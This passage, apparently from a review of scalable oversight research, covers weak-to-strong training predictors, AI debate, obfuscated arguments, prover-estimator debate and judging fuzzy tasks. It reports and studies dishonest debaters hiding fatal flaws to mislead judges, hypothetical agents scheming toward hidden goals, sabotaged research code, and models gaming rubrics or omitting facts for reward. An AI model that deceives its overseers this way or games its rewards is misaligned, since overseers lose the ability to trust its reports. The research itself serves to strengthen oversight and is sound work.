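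A low student error does not imply a large gain, because a better teacher usually produces a better student but leaves less room to improve on the teacher. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the teachers' quality. The tests also ranked teachers for one student on one dataset at a time, and the formula treats the spread of the true answers as a constant within each dataset, so comparing tasks would require more than the label-free part of the formula. The measure also has two adjustable settings, which control how much of each representation to keep and how strongly training limits what a model learns. If a developer tuned them to match observed errors, the forecast would depend on labels.

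### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

In the solubility example, the teacher that predicts 9 and 3 has an error of 10. Suppose a second teacher predicts 7 for both molecules, for an error of 4. The student can copy those predictions exactly, so its error is also 4, compared with 1 under the less accurate teacher. Choosing the teacher that produces the largest gain can also lead to a worse student. A third teacher that predicts 17 and −3 has an error of 104, and its student predicts 7 for both molecules. The gain is 100, but the student's error is still 4.

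Li and Cai work out this problem for squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which teacher to choose. In the example, if the true solubility of both molecules were 7 instead of 5, every model's predictions would stay the same, but the second teacher would be perfect and its student would beat the first teacher's student, which predicts 6. The representation measure therefore cannot guarantee which teacher is best, though it may track a trend across many real models.

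A few true labels are enough to narrow the choice. Li and Cai consider weighted mixtures of m teachers' labels and prove that the expected excess error of the chosen mixture is at most:

v² × (m − 1) / number of true labels

Here v² is an upper limit on the expected square of a true label. With five teachers, a limit of 2 and 400 labels, the excess is at most 0.02. The excess depends on the number of teachers, not on the size of the student's representation. For these students, training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing students trained separately, so the procedure amounts to training one student per teacher and using the labels to weight them.

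The experiments use only synthetic data. In one, the teachers' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their value to the student when their errors had no particular structure, but only 0.34 when the errors were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often real teachers make structured errors.

### Errors that teacher and student share

The second teacher was a poor choice because the student could easily adopt its mistake. A student that already makes the same mistakes is even less likely to reject them. Li and Cai cite Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) as evidence that gains depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

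The rate at which the two models agree is a poor warning sign, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Suppose a teacher and an untrained student each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of questions and share one error per 100 questions. If they instead agree on 94%, they share seven of the ten errors that each makes per 100. Calculating this overlap requires knowing both models' accuracy, which requires true labels.

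Models from one family may be especially prone to this. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify mistakes in mathematics and found similar mixes of error types in small and large Qwen models, and again in Llama models. This is only indirect evidence, since two models can make the same number of arithmetic errors on different problems. But it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers were more useful when they came from a different family than the solver.

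Knowing which errors the student and teacher share also helps to interpret misfit. After training, misfit can be small because the teacher was right or because the student tends to make the same errors.

### What pre-training has to supply

Two theory papers from May 2026 study what a student model must learn before it trains on the teacher's labels. Yao and colleagues model pre-training as finding a direction in the data that roughly matches the one the task depends on. They prove that a student starting close enough to the right direction moves towards it until the teacher's bias stops it. A student starting from a random direction fails on sufficiently hard tasks even with true labels.

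In real models, a linear classifier's accuracy on the activations measures how good the start is. For a Pythia model and harmlessness labels, this accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong performance between pre-training snapshots, and it predicted performance better than the usual pre-training loss did. The 90% figure may overstate how useful the measure is, because the snapshots cover all of pre-training and the earliest ones fail at everything, whereas a developer normally has to choose between finished models. The classifier also needs true labels, and the evidence comes from two preference datasets.

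Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, require less of the student, which need only have narrowed the task down to a small set of dimensions. Training on the teacher's labels then finds the right direction among them. The number of training steps required grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the number of those dimensions. With 100 relevant dimensions out of 10,000, that is about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A learner that didn't know the relevant dimensions would need on the order of 10,000 examples.

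The theory makes the testable prediction that, with equally good teachers, students should learn faster on tasks that occupy fewer dimensions of the students' activations. It also predicts that the student will keep its other skills, while ordinary training on true labels can damage skills related to the task. Awano and Suzuki confirmed their results only on synthetic data. Their proof also assumes that the student generates its own training examples, mostly within the relevant dimensions, and that the teacher's scores pass through a special transformation, neither of which happens in standard weak-to-strong training.

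### Labels needed and tasks tested

| Predictor | Available | True labels needed | Evidence beyond one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | After the student's training | Yes, to tell a gain from a loss | Molecules, language and images; often overstated the gain |
| Overlap density | Once the teacher is trained | Only to train the teacher | 19 language datasets, with cut-offs set anew for each |
| Representation measure | Before either model's training on the task | No, unless used to tune the settings | Eight datasets, ranking teachers within each |
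| Inherited error | After training one student per teacher | A few | Synthetic data only |
| Shared errors | Before the student's training | Yes | Indirect evidence from types of error |
| Linear classifier | Before the student's training | Yes | Two preference datasets, with a new classifier for each |
| Number of relevant dimensions | Before the student's training | Depends on how researchers identify them | Synthetic data only |

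Several of these predictors have worked on more than one dataset, but mostly for ranking teachers, students or training sets within each dataset. Predicting differences between tasks, such as a larger student helping on language tasks but hurting on chess, is harder, and none of these experiments included chess. For a new kind of task, a developer who can label a few hundred examples would probably learn more from a pilot than from these predictors. The developer would train a student on a small batch of the teacher's labels, then score both models on the examples the developer labeled. Like the audit for debate, this pilot requires correct answers for those examples.

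## Tasks with no answer key

A pilot, the audit for critics, the performance gap recovered (PGR) and every accuracy figure for debate all require correct answers to score against. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, and those tasks may have no such answers.

Without an answer key, an experimenter can't tell whether a judge has been informed or merely persuaded, but testing only on tasks that have one may overstate how well the methods work. A QuALITY question has an agreed answer because a passage in the story settles it, and a debater can quote that passage. People can agree on whether a program is correct because tests can expose its faults, and a critic can point to an input that makes it fail. The tasks that most need oversight are probably harder to check than these.

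Experimenters also tend to remove ambiguity. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people on physics problems. Debaters could ask a "question-definer", who did not see the debate, about a problem's wording. Otherwise, they might have spent the debate arguing over definitions. In real use, the main dispute may be over a definition.

### Three reasons for having no key

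*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, such as proving a theorem. People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to write down what makes it one. Oversight is needed for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

A task may lack a key for different reasons, and they affect what an experimenter can do about it.

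| Difficulty | Example | Possible substitute for testing |
|---|---|---|
| No one knows the answer | Whether a new model is covertly pursuing a hidden goal | A research question answered after the model's training data ends |
| Experts disagree | How much an experiment on one model reveals about another | None that all the experts would accept |
| The argument is too long to check | Whether a very large code change is safe | A problem with a known answer but a long justification |

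Bowkis and colleagues suggest the first substitute, along with tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, as in Cotra's sandwiching. Both require someone to establish the answer eventually, so they leave out questions that stay in dispute and cannot detect a mistake that all the experts share.

### One false claim in a thousand

Debate is meant to let a judge settle a long argument without checking all of it. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks out a false one, and they repeat this until the judge faces a claim small enough to settle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this matters because an AI's own reasoning may be short, while a version that a person could follow step by step may be far too long to write out. The method works only if the opponent knows which smaller claim is false.

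Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often prevent this. They had already closed several loopholes. For example, to stop debaters from changing the meaning of an earlier statement, they let the opponent question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement. But they couldn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

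A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. He picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can quickly show that the number is not prime, so she knows one of the two claims is false. But if she could reliably tell which one for any X, she could factor the number.

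The same trick works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each assertion again similarly, producing four claims and then eight, with only one false each time. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

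Suppose a judge thinks that an argument of this length is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false claim. She checks 50 claims at random and finds them all true. A flawed argument would pass this test 974/1,024, or 95.1%, of the time, so:

P(sound) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.951) = 0.513

Fifty checks have raised her confidence from 50% to 51.3%. She would have to check 512 claims to have an even chance of finding the false one. But if the conclusion fails only when at least a fifth of the claims are false, twenty random checks would expose a bad argument about 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few flaws.

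They did not think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because the dishonest argument looks so unlike the honest one. The physics problems worried them more. They believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every problem they had been studying, and the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Some already had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

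A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't. The evidence is limited because nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and because the debaters were people, who may be better or worse at this than models.

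Later experiments do little to settle how common the problem is. Irving considers them "too underpowered" to detect it. In the successful debates on code and logic, for example, one short objection was usually enough, so they could not test what happens when neither side can find the error.

### An opponent who only estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's job. He no longer has to find the false claim, only to give reasonable probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

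1. The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator, Bob, gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. She breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a new figure for the original claim. If it has moved in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it has moved the other way, she loses the difference.
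5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with larger stakes.
6. When a claim is small enough, a human verdict replaces Bob's new figure.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one for the human to judge and bets that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, even though Bob does not know which subclaim is false.

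Bob can also keep believing that the whole argument fails. Because he gives probabilities to combinations of subclaims, he can give each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true while holding that exactly one is false, which makes the chance that all ten are true zero. If he had to treat them as independent, the same estimates would imply a 35% chance that all ten were true. Alice's only other reward depends on how well her original answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, which favours true answers if Bob's estimates are good.

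Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her to this kind of reward, plus a small margin, using a bounded amount of extra computation. However, their construction of Bob uses the right answers, so the proof doesn't show that training will find such a Bob. The bound on his computation also grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per round. The guarantee applies to average rewards, so a single debate can still end with the wrong side ahead. Guan and Hou's unsuccessful experiment with very small models used a game of this kind.

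### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer every subclaim in her own argument correctly. Irving regards this as essential, because otherwise someone could use a mathematical trick to rewrite a problem so that it appeared to have plenty of independent evidence.

Her argument must also be stable. If each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε probability of changing, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which undermined its main theorem. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the separate probability of each subclaim.

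Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If four of six studies are favourable, overturning any one of those four destroys the majority. If one of the four is picked at random to be overturned, each has a 1/4 chance of being picked, so ρ, the inverse of that chance, is 4. In a proof with six necessary steps, overturning any one step destroys the conclusion. Each step has a 1/6 chance of being picked, so ρ is 6.

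The difference grows with the depth of the argument. The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal is roughly proportional to ρ raised to the number of levels. With three levels, this power is 64 for the drug studies and 216 for the proof, where debate does no better than checking branches at random.

Without stability, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but Alice may lose with a true one, so the method is safe but of little use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep this form of debate for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence. For a large code change, Alice would need enough tests to show that the code is probably correct even if Bob doubted any one of them.

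A single fatal flaw makes a short dispute easy to judge if the critic can find it. If nobody can, an argument that depends on every step is the hardest kind to judge. This difference explains the apparent conflict with the experiments in which debate helped most, where the critic could find the one passage or failing input that settled the matter.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a human verdict, which the theory assumes is correct. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for the tasks they care about. They consider a plan to have AI agents research whether the next generation of agents is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The agents would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability of scheming from many pieces of evidence.

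A method could break this assessment into smaller questions, but some of those would be fuzzy too. For example, a smaller question might be how relevant an experiment is if it used a model organism (a model that researchers deliberately gave a flaw to study it). Experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting a task is useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They leave open how often this is true in alignment research.

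Reliable parts aren't enough if their errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the initial probability of scheming is 50%, and each paper always gives a reassuring result if the agent isn't scheming and does so half the time if it is. If the papers were independent, ten reassuring results would reduce the probability of scheming to 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

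Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whatever the agent was like. A scheming agent then produces ten reassuring results with a probability of 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The probability of scheming is:

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) = 9.2%

That is about 90 times the first estimate, even though every paper reported its own result correctly. More papers based on the same theory could never bring it below 9.1%.

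Errors can also be correlated because the agents share training data or because human reviewers share biases. Training agents on human approval makes this worse, since the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods cannot satisfactorily recombine uncertain, correlated parts. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem, because Bob can state that several subclaims are either all true or all false. But it does not protect against a bias shared by the people who give the final verdicts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to future work.

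### Results on fuzzier tasks

The few results on partly fuzzy tasks are mixed. Saunders and colleagues' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries but did not clearly improve their comparisons of answers. On chat preferences, weak-to-strong training recovered little of the performance gap until AI agents found better methods, so fuzziness does not rule out large gains. But those gains were measured against people's recorded preferences, and a student model that matches them perfectly will also reproduce any mistakes in them.

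When nobody can verify the answers, using a stronger model's judgments as the answer key is risky, because whatever deceives the weaker judge may also deceive the stronger one. This happened to the gold-standard judge in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

Rubrics also split up a fuzzy task, by having a judge mark an answer against a list of criteria instead of giving one overall score. If *Rubric Curriculum RL* is right about creative tasks, rubrics should be most useful there, but only if somebody can write criteria that capture what makes a piece of work good. A model trained on an incomplete list can gain reward by meeting the listed criteria and neglecting everything else, much as Wu and colleagues' biography writer gained reward by leaving facts out.

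Research may be the most relevant test. In November 2026, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues reported in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate gave little or no improvement over a lone judge in detecting sabotaged research code.

### What Irving and Yudkowsky expect

With so little direct evidence, researchers disagree widely about whether the problem is solvable. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI risk. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed.

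Irving's disagreement does not imply that he thinks current methods are adequate. He co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* and the prover-estimator paper, which says that the broader safety case for debate "has a lot more holes to fill". He expects progress to come from better protocols and tests, and hopes for more debate experiments with people and for datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments. The makers of such a dataset could plant the flaws themselves and record where they were, which would give the makers an answer key that the debaters lacked. Good results on it would weaken one technical reason for pessimism, but Yudkowsky also doubts that existing institutions could do the work.
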